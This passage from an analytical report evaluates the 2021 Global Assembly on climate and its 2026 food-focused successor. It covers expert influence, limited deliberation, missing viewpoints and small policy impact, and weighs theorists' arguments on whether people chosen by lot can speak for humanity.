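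Expert influence is easiest to see on ecocide, the severe destruction of ecosystems, which campaigners want to make an international crime alongside genocide. On 21 October members watched a talk by Jojo Mehta, who runs the campaign group Stop Ecocide. No other talk on the evaluators' list deals with the subject. Nine days later, members approved a demand that international and national law make ecocide a crime. India CSR, a news site on corporate responsibility, quotes the assembly's definition, which covers unlawful or reckless acts by people who know that they are likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage". Members may well have agreed with this definition, but it came from a panel of lawyers that Mehta's organisation had convened, which had published it in June.

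The demand became weaker in the final version, which calls for protecting nature from ecocide "legally" and no longer mentions a crime. The final version also omits carbon taxes and overpopulation. It is shorter and more general, so members may have dropped these demands to save space rather than because they changed their minds.

### What members learned

Most members joined to learn about climate change, and everyone the evaluators interviewed reported learning and personal growth. Many had lived through floods, droughts or forest fires, and some hadn't connected these with climate change until they took part.

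According to the Global Assembly's summary of its report, the share of surveyed members who were "very interested" in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53% to 69%, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49% to 29%. These figures measure interest rather than knowledge. Some of the change may also be due to differences in who answered, since the response rate fell from 91% in the first survey to 70% in the last, according to Morán and colleagues.

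If the organisers took their percentages from those two surveys, 53% of 91 people and 69% of 70 people are both about 48. The number of very interested members may not have risen at all, if the less interested ones skipped the last survey. The evidence that political apathy fell is only slightly stronger. The number of apathetic members went from about 45 to 20, but it would have ended at 41 if all 21 missing respondents were still apathetic. These are worst cases, and it is unlikely that everyone who skipped the survey was uninterested. The organisers could settle this by comparing only members who answered both surveys.

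### Why there was so little debate

Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly was better at collective learning than at collective deliberation, by which they mean people weighing preferences, values and interests together. They base this on interviews, transcripts and their own observation of sessions.

Members described the assembly as a classroom, a training session or a course. Many treated facilitators as teachers. One member from Latin America was pleased that the "teacher" had praised them. An observer wrote that facilitators went around the screen "as if there was a graded recitation", inviting each person in turn to answer and then affirming what they said. One facilitator noticed that people often paraphrased the text and that it was hard to find out what they themselves thought.

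The design encouraged this. Many members hadn't had time to prepare, so some facilitators spent much of a session reading the booklet aloud. The expert talks were recorded, so members could watch them when their connection allowed but couldn't ask the speakers questions. One member asked why Vaine Wichman, a witness from the Cook Islands, had talked only about women artisans. The facilitator wasn't supposed to answer such questions and no expert was present, so the discussion stopped. The committee answered questions in writing between sessions, but the evaluators count only one plenary at which members could question experts.

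A member from Central Africa would accept answers only from experts and facilitators, not from other members. This is sensible for questions about the atmosphere, but it becomes a problem when the question is who should pay for cutting emissions. A climate scientist has no special authority on that question, and other members may have much to say about it.

Members were also reluctant to offend each other. One from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal power plant on their home island, but kept silent to spare the feelings of a Chinese member in their group. Only a worldwide assembly could have held this sort of discussion, between someone who lived near the plant and someone from the country that owned it. The Chinese member might not have minded, or might have had complaints about coal at home.

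Politeness was partly the members' own choice. The organisers suggested a short list of principles for conversation, including honesty and openness to changing one's mind. The version members approved also includes a principle of friendship, with the words "joy, understanding, and togetherness", and one about voicing disagreements politely. Neither forbids criticism, but someone unsure whether to mention a coal plant could easily take them as a reason not to.

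The organisers planned for members to weigh trade-offs. On 14 October, groups compared three IPCC pathways, with very low, intermediate and very high emissions. Facilitators read out the social, political and economic changes that each pathway required and its likely consequences. They then asked why someone might prefer one pathway to another, which one the group preferred, and what the arguments against that choice were. Across this session and two later ones, the scripts allowed about 100 minutes for this discussion. With full translation, each member of a typical group of five would have had less than eight minutes to speak.

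The exercise also bundled many decisions into one. Members couldn't choose, for example, rapid cuts in emissions without changes in what people eat. According to the script, the world could reach the Paris targets only by committing to every action in the very-low pathway, which made the other two pathways hard to defend. Members chose the most ambitious pathway. Curato and colleagues find this unsurprising because the groups had not discussed its costs in any depth.

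Ecocide was among the subjects members discussed most fully, but the evaluators found that even here members justified making it a crime with broad principles such as fairness and didn't look closely at how the law would work. Members could have asked, for instance, whether a minister who approves a coal plant to bring electricity to poor villages should risk prison. To answer, they would have had to weigh protecting the environment against helping the poor.

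Members disagreed about coal. Facilitators told Morán and colleagues that open differences were rare and mostly divided people from richer and poorer countries. They said phasing out coal was one of the exceptions because it had real consequences for some members' lives. In December the groups watched an extract from the COP26 session that had weakened the summit's text on coal, then a talk on energy by two fellow members. The seventh clause, which asks for support through "a gradual change", may be a result of this argument, in which case the disagreement made the Declaration more specific.

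### Which opinions were missing

Curato and colleagues sorted members' statements from the breakout groups into the main types of argument that scholars have identified in the worldwide climate debate. In most statements, members assumed that technology, regulation and markets could solve the problem within the present economic system. One member, for example, hoped that electric and other new vehicles would reduce fuel consumption. Others spoke about climate justice, including one from Asia who said that developed countries owed their rich lifestyles to the goods and resources of developing ones.

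The evaluators found no climate denial in the assembly, no fundamental criticism of capitalism or economic growth, and little discussion of adaptation. They found similar gaps in the minutes of the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, and conjecture that the committee's five-year focus may partly explain the gaps in the assembly. Politeness, translation and real agreement could also explain them, and the best explanation may differ for each gap.

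Adaptation is the strongest case for blaming the agenda. The committee concentrated on cutting emissions, and the pathways differed in emissions but not in preparation for climate change. Members had good reason to care about adaptation. Mulki Devi, a farmer from the Indian state of Bihar, told COP26 that heat and changing rainfall were ruining crops. The committee can't have overlooked adaptation through ignorance, since Huq was one of the world's best-known experts on it.

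But members could change the agenda in November, when they proposed topics for the last block. Their top three were education, monitoring and enforcement, and the energy transition. Adaptation was not among them, so the committee's agenda was no longer the only reason it was left out. Nearly six weeks of material about emissions may, however, have affected which topics members considered suitable.

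The agenda also worked against degrowth, because all of the IPCC's standard pathways assume that the world economy keeps growing. However, few members may have favored degrowth to begin with. It is prominent among academics and activists, whose debates supplied the evaluators' categories. Most members earned less than $10 a day and might never have thought of shrinking economies, even if only rich ones. If so, an assembly that mirrors humanity would say little about degrowth unless an expert brought it up. The evaluators are right that members never heard the case for degrowth, but the absence of degrowth isn't good evidence that anyone suppressed members' opinions.

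The absence of climate denial is more puzzling, because 32% of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis. If the organisers had mixed members at random into 20 groups of five, about 17 of the groups would have had at least one person who held that view. Those members may have kept quiet out of politeness. On 16 October, members also approved principles that committed them to solutions that "directly and quickly address the problems of climate change and ecological crisis". Anyone who denied those problems would have had to argue against a text the assembly had just adopted.

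A simpler explanation is that few of the 32% were deniers. Many of the members Curato and colleagues interviewed felt they hadn't known enough about climate change to answer the recruitment question meaningfully. Someone who says "no" because the term "climate crisis" means little to them may well say "yes" after spending a week looking at temperature charts.

Translation is the weakest explanation for the absence of climate denial and degrowth arguments. Translators shortened what members said and could easily have dropped an unusual argument. But 36% of members needed no translator, and the evaluators found no denial or degrowth among them either, so translators probably left at most a few such remarks out of the English record.

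### How to tell the explanations apart

Facilitators recorded the sessions from the first day, so researchers could check when opinions disappeared. If members criticised economic growth on 9 October but had stopped by the end of the month, the expert material or the atmosphere in the groups probably discouraged them. If they never criticised it, they probably hadn't held that opinion. Bilingual listeners could also check the recordings for anything the translators left out.

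The explanations that members sent with their votes would help test whether politeness kept them from objecting in discussion. If the explanations include objections that nobody had raised aloud, members were holding back. The test would work best for members who could type their own messages, since others had to dictate theirs to a host.

It is harder to establish whether members really agreed. In the final survey, 55% of the 70 respondents thought that only a few other members had different views from theirs, and 21% thought that none did. Because the question was about other people's opinions, members would answer this way if they agreed, but also if everyone who disagreed had kept quiet. Organisers would learn more by asking members privately for their own opinions on growth, coal and adaptation before the first session and after the last.

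The best test of framing and expert material would be an experiment in a future assembly. Organisers could randomly assign ten of 20 groups a five-year horizon and the other ten a twenty-year horizon, or show a talk on degrowth to only half the groups. With so few groups, they would detect only large effects. Suppose degrowth came up in seven of the ten groups with the longer horizon and in one of the other ten. If the horizon made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The groups would have to work separately until the organisers had compared them, because plenaries and merged drafts spread ideas from one group to all the others. Because the experiment would treat members differently, the organisers should tell them about it and let every group see all the material before the final vote.

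### The defence that members gave moral guidance

The committee's defenders can answer that it wanted moral guidance from the members, not detailed policy. The organisers' timetable supports them, since the October sessions on the text for COP26 were titled "Developing Principles to Guide Discussions". On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody worked out who would prosecute ecocide, because lawyers and diplomats can do that. The members were there to say things like who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, and they can argue that a farmer in Bihar is as well placed as anyone to judge that.

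This is a good answer to the complaint that the Declaration lacks detail, but a weaker one to the complaint about trade-offs, because much of moral guidance is about what should give way when two good things conflict. Ministers already know that people want both a healthy environment and a fair energy transition. They might have learned something from how much longer members would let a poor country burn coal, and what members thought that country owed the people living beside the power plants.

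The defence also fits badly with the five-year horizon. Elected governments plan roughly five years ahead, but what people owe to later generations is a moral question with no such limit. The facilitators had opened the assembly by asking members what lives they wanted for their great-grandchildren. Whether economies should keep growing is part of that question, so a committee seeking moral guidance had less reason to leave out growth than one seeking a list of policies.

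## What the assembly changed at COP26 and afterwards

No government had asked the assembly's members for guidance, so negotiators at COP26 did not have to read or answer their Declaration. The organisers tried to make up for this by "docking", their word for connecting the assembly to an existing institution. Curato and colleagues describe the connection as unofficial. The organisers looked for people at the summit who would listen to the assembly and events where it could be heard.

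### What docking achieved

Each UN climate summit has a "blue zone", which admits only accredited people such as delegates, observers and journalists, and a "green zone", which is open to the public. The Global Assembly appeared at five blue-zone events and two green-zone ones. Organisations lobby for blue-zone slots, so getting five was a good result for a project that had barely started. But all seven events took place outside the formal negotiations.

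The assembly's main event at COP26 was in the green zone on 1 November, the summit's second day. Assembly members read out the Declaration over Zoom. The speakers included Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, and Laurence Tubiana, an architect of the Paris Agreement. Tubiana heads the European Climate Foundation, which helped fund the assembly. By April 2023 the recording had about 7,800 views, making it the third most watched green-zone session on the summit's YouTube channel. Few people watch such sessions, so the ranking is weaker evidence of public interest than it seems.

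The organisers also collected endorsements from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who called the assembly a practical way to speed up action, and Alok Sharma, the president of COP26, who called it "a fantastic initiative". Their support helped people notice the assembly, but neither could make other governments act on its proposals. According to Mellier and Wilson, Guterres also credited members with helping to send the message that people everywhere want "bold, ambitious climate action". That was in October 2021, when members were at most still drafting their text, so he was probably looking for support rather than advice.

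### Why it had so little influence on policy

Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. They interviewed no negotiators, so they could have missed a delegate whom the Declaration impressed. But Mellier and Wilson, who helped organise the assembly and had reason to claim success, also assume that its impact was limited.

Timing was one obstacle, because members approved their interim text only the day before the summit opened. By then governments had mostly settled their positions, and the organisers had no time to campaign for the text. The organisers later presented at the UN Environment Assembly and at Stockholm+50, a UN environmental meeting in 2022, but did not manage to do so at the UNFCCC's mid-year sessions in Bonn, where negotiators prepare the next summit.

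Even if the Declaration had come out earlier, it would have been too broad. Negotiators at a climate summit work through an agenda of specific items, and much of the Declaration matched none of them. Making ecocide an international crime, for example, is up to the member states of the International Criminal Court. Curato and colleagues suggest choosing one agenda item on which ordinary people's moral judgement might carry weight. In 2021 that could have been whether rich countries should pay for the damage climate change does to poor ones, which governments were arguing about in Glasgow. But members would then have less freedom to set their own agenda, as someone in the Central Circle pointed out to the evaluators.

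The organisers also lacked experience in climate diplomacy. "We are governance people, not climate people," one of them said. Another thought they needed a better map of which international institutions control what. They had to learn this while recruiting members, managing hosts and preparing sessions, and they discussed docking in whatever time was left.

The organisers based their strategy partly on the assumption that institutions would ignore the members' recommendations unless they came under outside pressure. Some in the Central Circle therefore concentrated on making the assembly known, and said their aim was "not to inform a political chamber". This was realistic for a first attempt, but it made the assembly more likely to have little influence, because people put less work into asking when they expect a refusal.

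It also differed from what the organisers told the public. On their website they described the assembly as an attempt "to influence COP 26", and in the press pack they spoke of a profound effect on climate decisions within three years. They did not consistently call 2021 a pilot until later. Members had taken the larger ambition seriously. Mellier and Wilson report that members became more pessimistic after watching the summit, and one from Western Asia told the evaluators that "the result remained the same". The organisers had asked members for 68 hours of their time. If organisers expect governments to ignore an assembly, they should tell people so before they agree to take part.

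Another reason may matter as much as any of these, though the evaluators mention it only in passing. The Declaration's moral positions were close to those of environmental NGOs, youth groups, Indigenous peoples' organisations and the small island states, so delegates from small islands already agreed with it and delegates from oil exporters had heard such positions before.

### What it changed for members and in the media

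The assembly had a much clearer effect on its members. Some told the evaluators that they now recycled or used less plastic. Others became activists or appeared in television programmes about climate change. One left their job to work for an environmental NGO, and another was named "Woman of the Year" by her city. The interviews don't show how common such changes were.

The surveys covered more people. In one, 97% of respondents called the experience very or quite valuable, although many of them answered through their hosts. If this was the final survey, which 70% of members answered, then about 68% of all members said this. The share who found it valuable is probably higher, but members who had lost interest were less likely to reply.

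Mellier and Wilson also report that the share of members who felt they had a great deal of influence on the climate crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points, though that could partly reflect who stopped answering the surveys. The rise in the share who felt they understood other people's concerns very well, from 28% to 60%, is more robust. Even if the first figure came from the best-attended survey and the second from the last one, the number of members who felt this way rose from at most 27 to about 41, counting only those who answered.

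Few people outside the assembly heard about it. Curato and colleagues found 56 online articles in English from 20 countries, mostly India and Britain. Searching only in English must have missed some coverage, particularly in Latin America and East Asia, and a count of articles doesn't show how many people read them. All but two of the articles were positive, partly because journalists relied heavily on the organisers. The Central Circle's views made up 34% of the views in the coverage, and assembly members' views only 8%.

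Local publicity was uneven. Some hosts arranged interviews or met officials, but one in Latin America sent press packs to several outlets and got no reply. A host in South Asia thought a more basic problem was that "citizens' assembly" was a term from the global North that meant little to people locally. The assembly's Twitter account had 2,225 followers. One member from Latin America said that people in their community had heard of neither COP26 nor the Global Assembly. The limited publicity matters because the organisers had hoped that public attention would put pressure on institutions.

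### A successor with a government behind it

Mellier and Wilson had suggested launching a permanent assembly at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Instead, a coalition to establish one began in New York that month. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Bringing citizens to the heart of climate negotiations* (2025) lists the coalition's hosts, including the Iswe Foundation, where Mellier and Wilson work, and names the government of Brazil and the Wellcome Trust as supporters.

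Brazil was to preside over COP30 in Belém in November 2025. It made the Global Citizens' Assembly part of its Global Mutirão, a campaign for collective climate action named after a Brazilian word for communal work. This successor to the 2021 assembly therefore had the backing of a government with a leading role at the summit, which the 2021 assembly had lacked.

In 2024 the coalition considered an assembly of 300 members, and in 2025 CarbonCopy, an Indian climate news site, gave the number as 150. The assembly that met from 17 January to 14 March 2026 had 105 members. Organisers prepared it in the run-up to COP30, but it started two months after that summit ended, and its recommendations were meant for COP31 in Antalya, Turkey.

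The method was much the same as in 2021, with a location lottery, community hosts and a second lottery. Regional lead organisations now found the hosts. For example, the British charity Community Organisers was responsible for North America and the United Kingdom, according to its *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026). The table compares the two assemblies.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100, from 49 countries and territories | 105, from at least 60 |
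| Meetings | 68 hours in 20 sessions | 42 hours in 14 sessions |
| Candidates wanted from each host | 4–6 | 5–10 |
| Question | How to address the climate and ecological crisis | What changes, if any, to make to how we grow, share, eat and use food |
| Government backing | Endorsements and a Scottish grant | Brazil, as president of COP30 |
| Text ready | One day before COP26 | About eight months before COP31 |

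The organisers of the successor assembly corrected several faults of the 2021 assembly. Members had a lighter timetable, and their text was ready long before the summit. The narrower question covered both the causes and the impacts of climate change, so adaptation was on the agenda from the start. Because the question included the words "if any", members could also answer that nothing should change. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly, members were to consider who would gain or lose from each approach, and how to limit the harm, before drafting anything.

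Other faults remained. Each member still relied on a single host for recruitment, practical help and translation. The organisers' web pages give neither the assembly's budget nor the number of languages, which makes it hard to tell what each seat cost or whether translation improved. Organisers and their partners wrote most of the published accounts, which describe the planned discussions better than the ones that took place.

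The narrower question seems to have helped, as the 22 "Calls to Action" are more specific than the Declaration of 2021. Rich Wilson writes for Democracy Without Borders that the one that took longest to agree calls for at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice rather than output. Anyone with a government's accounts could check whether it had done this. Members also called for binding standards and penalties for companies, and rejected the idea that consumers should solve the problem by shopping differently. They wanted to protect forests by phasing down industrial animal farming, which would be costly for Brazil, a major food producer and the assembly's main sponsor.

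The organisers then published the results in a second form, a series called Deep Dives. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, a summary by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more democracy, explains that the series drew its themes from the assembly, local assemblies, other participatory projects and expert review. This mix may make the series more useful to a ministry, but it also makes it harder to tell what the 105 members decided. Their selection by lottery gives no special authority to the material from other sources.

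### What governments promised and what followed

On 20 November 2025, Brazil's COP30 presidency launched a Citizens' Track, meant to link local assemblies around the world to a permanent global one. The announcement, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), promised ordinary citizens "a direct, formal role" in international climate policy. A Brazilian official confirmed that the presidency would arrange a formal presentation of the findings at the next mid-year meeting in Bonn.

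The word "formal" was an exaggeration, because a presidency runs the talks for a year, but only the countries in the UNFCCC can change its rules. After the summit, the organisers were still campaigning for a formal track, as the title of the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track* shows. Marcele Oliveira, the youth climate champion of COP30, saw the difficulty during the summit and wrote in *A Global Citizens' Assembly could be COP30's boldest legacy* that the next presidency had to keep the idea alive.

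It is unclear whether the presentation in Bonn took place. Mehr Demokratie and Community Organisers both report that the organisers shared the calls at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, and neither mentions Bonn. That event brings together campaigners, scientists and officials, but it isn't part of the UN negotiations. Wilson wrote only that the recommendations "will aim to feed into" the UN process.

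Food was a difficult subject to bring to the UN climate talks. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, governments had left it out of the main COP30 text, and their separate agriculture talks ended without a substantive outcome. Those talks were due to continue in 2026, so the assembly at least had an agenda item it could try to influence, which the 2021 assembly did not have.

COP31 then ended without agreement on its main text, the Antalya Pact, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, UN climate chief Stiell (2026) lists decisions on adaptation, finance and help for workers in the energy transition, among others. There is no public sign so far that the 22 calls influenced any of them.

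The organisers cannot be blamed for the pact's failure, but it shows the limits of tying an assembly to an institution that needs consensus, where a few countries can block a text however many citizens support it. Curato and colleagues had advised future organisers to look beyond the UNFCCC, for example to the World Bank or the World Trade Organization. This is good advice for farm subsidies, which national governments pay and world trade rules restrict. A finance minister could adopt the assembly's call on subsidies without waiting for other countries.

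### Ten million participants and a permanent assembly

The organisers of the 2021 assembly wanted a permanent assembly with over ten million participants a year by 2030. So far they have completed two lottery-chosen assemblies with about 200 members in total. They also have a coalition and an online platform, Assemblis, for running local meetings. Some of these meetings have taken place, including one that Anna Mbabazi, a farmer who took part in 2026, held in her village in Uganda. The Global Citizens' Assembly also backs a campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI.

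About 1,300 people attended community assemblies in 2021. The organisers hoped to involve 10,000 people in the successor by COP30. Around the time of that summit, the Global Citizens' Assembly reported "dozens of local conversations" over the past year. Fifty conversations of 25 people each would have involved 1,250 people, about as many as in 2021. Brazil's presidency nevertheless announced a target of more than 100,000 participants in the first cycle of the Citizens' Track and a million by 2028.

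Even if the first cycle reached 100,000 people in 2026, the number would have to more than triple every year to reach ten million in 2030. At 25 people per meeting, that would take 400,000 meetings a year, or about 1,100 a day. Schools or faith groups could conceivably hold that many if they adopted the format as a routine, as Mellier and Wilson propose. Judging by the results so far, volunteers who download a toolkit will not hold enough meetings to reach that number.

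A permanent assembly needs regular funding and a place in an institution that outlasts a single COP presidency, but it doesn't need ten million participants. Curato and colleagues mention one modest possibility. The UNFCCC recognises nine groups of observers, including businesses, trade unions, farmers and young people, and the assembly's organisers could try to establish a tenth for citizens. Negotiators still wouldn't have to answer the assembly's recommendations, but it would no longer need an invitation from each new host country.

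## Whether people chosen by lot can speak for humanity

A recognised place at the UN climate talks would give an assembly regular access to negotiators, but negotiators could still ask whom its members spoke for. The organisers of the 2021 assembly answered that members "represented only themselves" but together "approximated a descriptive sample of the global human population", according to a glossary that Curato and colleagues adapted from the organisers' report. The evaluators also quote a grander phrase, a "snapshot of the human family".

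People chosen by lot can each speak only for themselves and still, as a group, show what humanity thinks, just as respondents to a good opinion poll show what the public thinks. But pollsters publish percentages, while the Global Assembly published a single text, the People's Declaration, which readers could easily take for the voice of humanity.

People who say that a lottery-chosen group speaks for the public may mean any of three things:

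- **Evidence:** the group's conclusions show what the public would think if it had studied the issue.
- **Fairness:** everyone had an equal chance to take part.
- **Authority:** the group may decide for everyone else.

A body can have any one of evidence of public opinion, fair selection and authority to decide for others without having the other two. An opinion poll provides evidence, but its respondents decide nothing. A school that allots its last places by lottery treats applicants fairly, but the winners don't speak for the losers. An elected parliament has authority to make laws even if its members are much richer than the voters.

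### Evidence of what informed people would think

The evidence claim comes mainly from James Fishkin, an American political scientist who devised the Deliberative Poll. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the same people together for a few days with balanced briefing materials, moderated small groups and experts to question. At the end, participants answer the original questions again. In a 2011 Deliberative Poll in Japan, support for a pension system based on individual investment fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% afterwards, when participants had considered the risk to their own retirement. The first figure estimates what the public thought, and the second estimates what it would have thought under better conditions.

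The philosopher Cristina Lafont compares random selection to a mirror, because it reproduces the population in miniature, and deliberation to a filter, because it removes hasty opinions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) objects that deliberation makes the participants less representative. Once they have studied a subject, they know more than other citizens and often disagree with them, so she thinks it would be "a clear case of usurpation" to call the participants' views the voice of the people.

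Lafont objects to how people use the evidence from Deliberative Polls. She accepts that a well-run poll can show what an informed public would think, or more precisely what the majority would think, because participants usually still disagree at the end.

Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, doubts that real assemblies closely resemble the population even at the start. In a symposium on *Open Democracy*, a book by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, he reports that well over 90% of the people drawn for assemblies in Canada and the Netherlands refused to take part, and that well-educated people ended up with more than double their share of the seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare can correct much of this, and that elected parliaments are far less representative.

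The Global Assembly supports Landemore's view for the traits its organisers measured, since people with the most schooling held only about 1.3 times their proportional share of the seats. Achen's worry applies more to traits that nobody measured, such as ties to NGOs.

Even with a perfect sample, the Declaration would be harder to use as evidence than a Deliberative Poll. Participants in Fishkin's polls are under no pressure to agree, and researchers report how many hold each opinion before and after deliberating. Members of the Global Assembly worked towards a common text, and without vote counts readers can't tell how many members supported each clause.

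### A fair chance to take part

Landemore's case for lotteries depends more on equality. In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, Landemore (2017) warned that deliberative democracy could become obsolete if theorists tied it too closely to representative government. In *Open Democracy* she proposes a large assembly, chosen by lottery, that makes laws on any subject. Other citizens could influence it through petitions, an online platform and referendums. She argues that elections favour people who are exceptional in some way, whereas a lottery gives ordinary people equal access to lawmaking. If the members change regularly, more people get a turn.

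In a small state, an equal chance of being chosen is worth having. Ancient Athens drew a council of 500 citizens by lottery each year. By a common estimate it had 30,000 citizens, so there was a seat each year for one in 60. An equal chance at one of the Global Assembly's 100 seats would have been 1 in 78 million. Over 80 years of annual assemblies that size, a person's chance of being chosen would be about one in a million. With ten million participants a year, the organisers' target for 2030, it would rise to about one in ten if all of them were chosen by lottery. The target therefore matters more for fairness than for evidence, which would need only a few thousand people.

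A tiny chance of being selected can be fair, because it gives nobody privileged access, but it is hardly participation. In Mansbridge's symposium, Daniela Cammack, who studies Greek democracy, argues that citizens also need ways of taking part that depend only on their own choice. Staying home from a meeting that anyone can attend suggests that a person is content to let others decide, but being left out by a lottery does not.

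Landemore objects to open meetings because most people have to work and the people who do attend are unrepresentative. Aristotle remarked that farmers rarely came to the Athenian assembly. The Global Assembly tried to combine selection by lot with open participation by adding open community assemblies to the Core Assembly, but few people came to them.

The organisers did better at making it possible for selected people to take part, an aspect of fairness that these theorists discuss less. An equal chance of selection does not help someone who would have to refuse the seat. Community hosts gave practical help that allowed people who were offline or could not read to participate. The unfairness arose earlier, in how some hosts had recruited people.

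### Authority and blind deference

Lafont argues mainly against the authority claim. In her view, people govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they live under as their own, and they can't do this if they simply have to obey a group chosen by lottery. She calls such obedience blind deference. Lafont (2020) explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect someone else's decisions to match those they would make themselves if they had the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about pension law can avoid doing so by choosing a party that shares her values.

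Lafont argues that people outside a citizens' assembly can't assume that its majority shares their values. The members are ordinary citizens like them, but a group that mirrors a divided public must include people with opposite values. Suppose a South African coal miner hears that a majority of a global assembly wants to close the mines. Some members probably share his priorities and others don't, and he can't tell from the result alone which of them won. He could read their reasons, but if these persuade him, he is trusting his own judgement rather than the assembly. If they don't, he has no representative to vote out.

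Lafont objects to the argument that the miner should defer because the assembly is more likely to be right than he is. She answers that this would be a reason to choose experts, or to exclude anyone likely to be biased, as courts do with juries. It would also be an argument against elections, in which people vote without having deliberated first.

Ten scholars debated her position in a special issue of the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, which Vrydagh (2020) summarises in *Democracy without Shortcuts*. Fishkin replies that governments have to follow some version of public opinion, and that an informed majority is a better guide than an uninformed one. He adds that outsiders need not follow that majority blindly, since organisers can publish the reasons that changed participants' minds. He would still prefer everyone to deliberate, and has proposed a paid national holiday for this, called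 Deliberation Day.

Robert Goodin, another political theorist, imagines a citizen who accepts a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule lets each person get their way as often as possible. This citizen has a good reason to defer to majorities. Lafont concedes this but adds that people care less about how often they lose than about what they lose. For example, a Pacific islander might be in the majority in nine votes out of ten and still lose her island because of the tenth.

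Mansbridge's defence, as Lafont understands it, is that citizens don't defer blindly to a body if they have authorised it and can withdraw their consent. Lafont replies that people who hand every decision to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can dismiss him later. Mansbridge's defence wouldn't apply to the Global Assembly in any case, because the world's people hadn't authorised it and had no way to dismiss it.

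Landemore would not give such a body authority either. She writes in her reply to critics that a system like hers needs referendums in which the whole people can authorise it, and no worldwide referendum has ever taken place. Dryzek and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing an assembly that need only advise. They accept the usual justifications for global democracy, but not the assumption that it must copy the institutions of democratic states.

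The organisers' goal was less clear. In their Carnegie Endowment article, Mellier and Wilson describe it as "citizen power that is independent of institutional power". If this means putting public pressure on governments, it needs no authorisation, because anyone may campaign, but Lafont's objection applies in full if it means making decisions that governments must carry out.

Lafont does see a use for lottery-chosen groups that cannot decide anything. She thinks they could do the most for democracy in international politics, where governments negotiate agreements that voters have barely heard of. Members would study a trade treaty, for instance, and warn the public about the parts that affect its basic interests, so that citizens could debate them in time. By this standard, the Global Assembly's failing was that few people heard of it. Climate change was also an odd choice of subject, since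 the public already knew it was important. A single COP26 agenda item that few people understood would have suited Lafont's purpose better.

### What is different about the whole world

A national assembly reports to a public that shares news media, political parties and elections, so its conclusions can start a debate that eventually changes a government. A farmer in Bihar and a voter in Texas don't share such a debate, even if both hear about the same global assembly's declaration.

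The world also lacks a government that could adopt an assembly's proposals and answer to voters for the results. The law professor Ethan Leib points out in Mansbridge's symposium that juries, also unelected, are accountable partly because judges supervise them and courts explain their role. Members of the Global Assembly had no comparable institution above them. Democracy Without Borders reports on a proposal to let each UN body convene its own advisory assembly and perhaps to require the body to respond to the assembly's recommendations. This would give assemblies someone to report to, but UN bodies answer to governments, many of them unelected.

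Some members of any worldwide assembly will live in states that punish dissent, so their votes are weaker evidence of what they think. Suppose 60 of 100 members privately support a statement condemning governments that hide pollution data. If 30 of the 100 live in states that punish dissent, and support is equally common there, 18 of those 30 support the statement. If half of the 18 are afraid and vote "undecided", the count falls from 60 to 51, a bare majority.

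The evaluators identified the members they interviewed only by region, and withheld some interviewers' names because the names would have revealed the members' countries. Members are much harder to protect this way during an assembly, where they see each other on screen. The votes in 2021 were also not fully secret. A secret ballot on members' own devices would help those who can read and have a safe connection.

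However, a lottery has more to offer at the world scale than at the national one for people whose own state doesn't represent them. The Chinese government chooses China's negotiators, but it did not choose the 18 members from the points in China. A refugee may have no vote in the country she fled or in the one where she lives, yet a lottery that selects places can still select her camp. Such a lottery won't reliably include refugees, because forcibly displaced people are a little over 1% of humanity and, like any group of that size, would often have no seat among 100.

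### Equal weight or more for the most deeply affected

The usual argument for including foreigners and refugees is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* points out that cities, companies and countries constantly make decisions that affect people elsewhere, as with climate change. A narrower principle would include only those subject to the resulting rules. Lafont thinks the two principles belong together, because justice requires people to regulate fairly how they affect one another, and democracy requires that everyone subject to those regulations can see themselves as having made them.

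Climate change affects everyone, though not equally. The all-affected principle seems to recommend a lottery in which everyone has the same chance, but in *Towards a principle of most-deeply affected* (2022), the political theorist Afsoun Afsahi argues that the people a decision affects most deeply have a stronger claim to a say in it. She counts the effects of history as well as those of the decision itself, and is concerned with groups such as Indigenous peoples, ethnic minorities, the poor and refugees. Suppose a flood poses the same danger to a hotel owner who built on the beach for the view and an Indigenous family whose grandparents the government had moved there by force. On Afsahi's principle, the family has the stronger claim because of that history.

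Organisers could apply this principle by giving such people extra seats. Suppose an assembly of 100 is deciding whether the whole world should pay to protect or relocate coastal communities, and that 1% of humanity would lose their homes to the sea, 9% would suffer serious damage, and 90% would mainly pay. The table shows how many seats each group would get if everyone counted equally, and under two sets of weights.

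| Group | Equal weight | Weights of 30, 5 and 1 | Weights of 40, 7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose their homes | 1 | 18 | 21 |
| Would suffer serious damage | 9 | 27 | 33 |
| Would mainly pay | 90 | 55 | 46 |
| Vote if everyone follows their own interest | 10–90 | 45–55 | 54–46 |

With equal weight, one person has to explain to 99 others what it means to lose an island, whereas extra weight could put people in that position in most of the breakout groups. But the last two columns show that whoever chooses between two defensible sets of weights could decide the vote. Members may still vote against their own interests after hearing each other, which is a large part of the case for deliberation. Deciding who is most deeply affected is also hard. On a proposal to phase out coal, a miner who would lose his livelihood and an islander who would lose her home both qualify, and they want opposite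 things.

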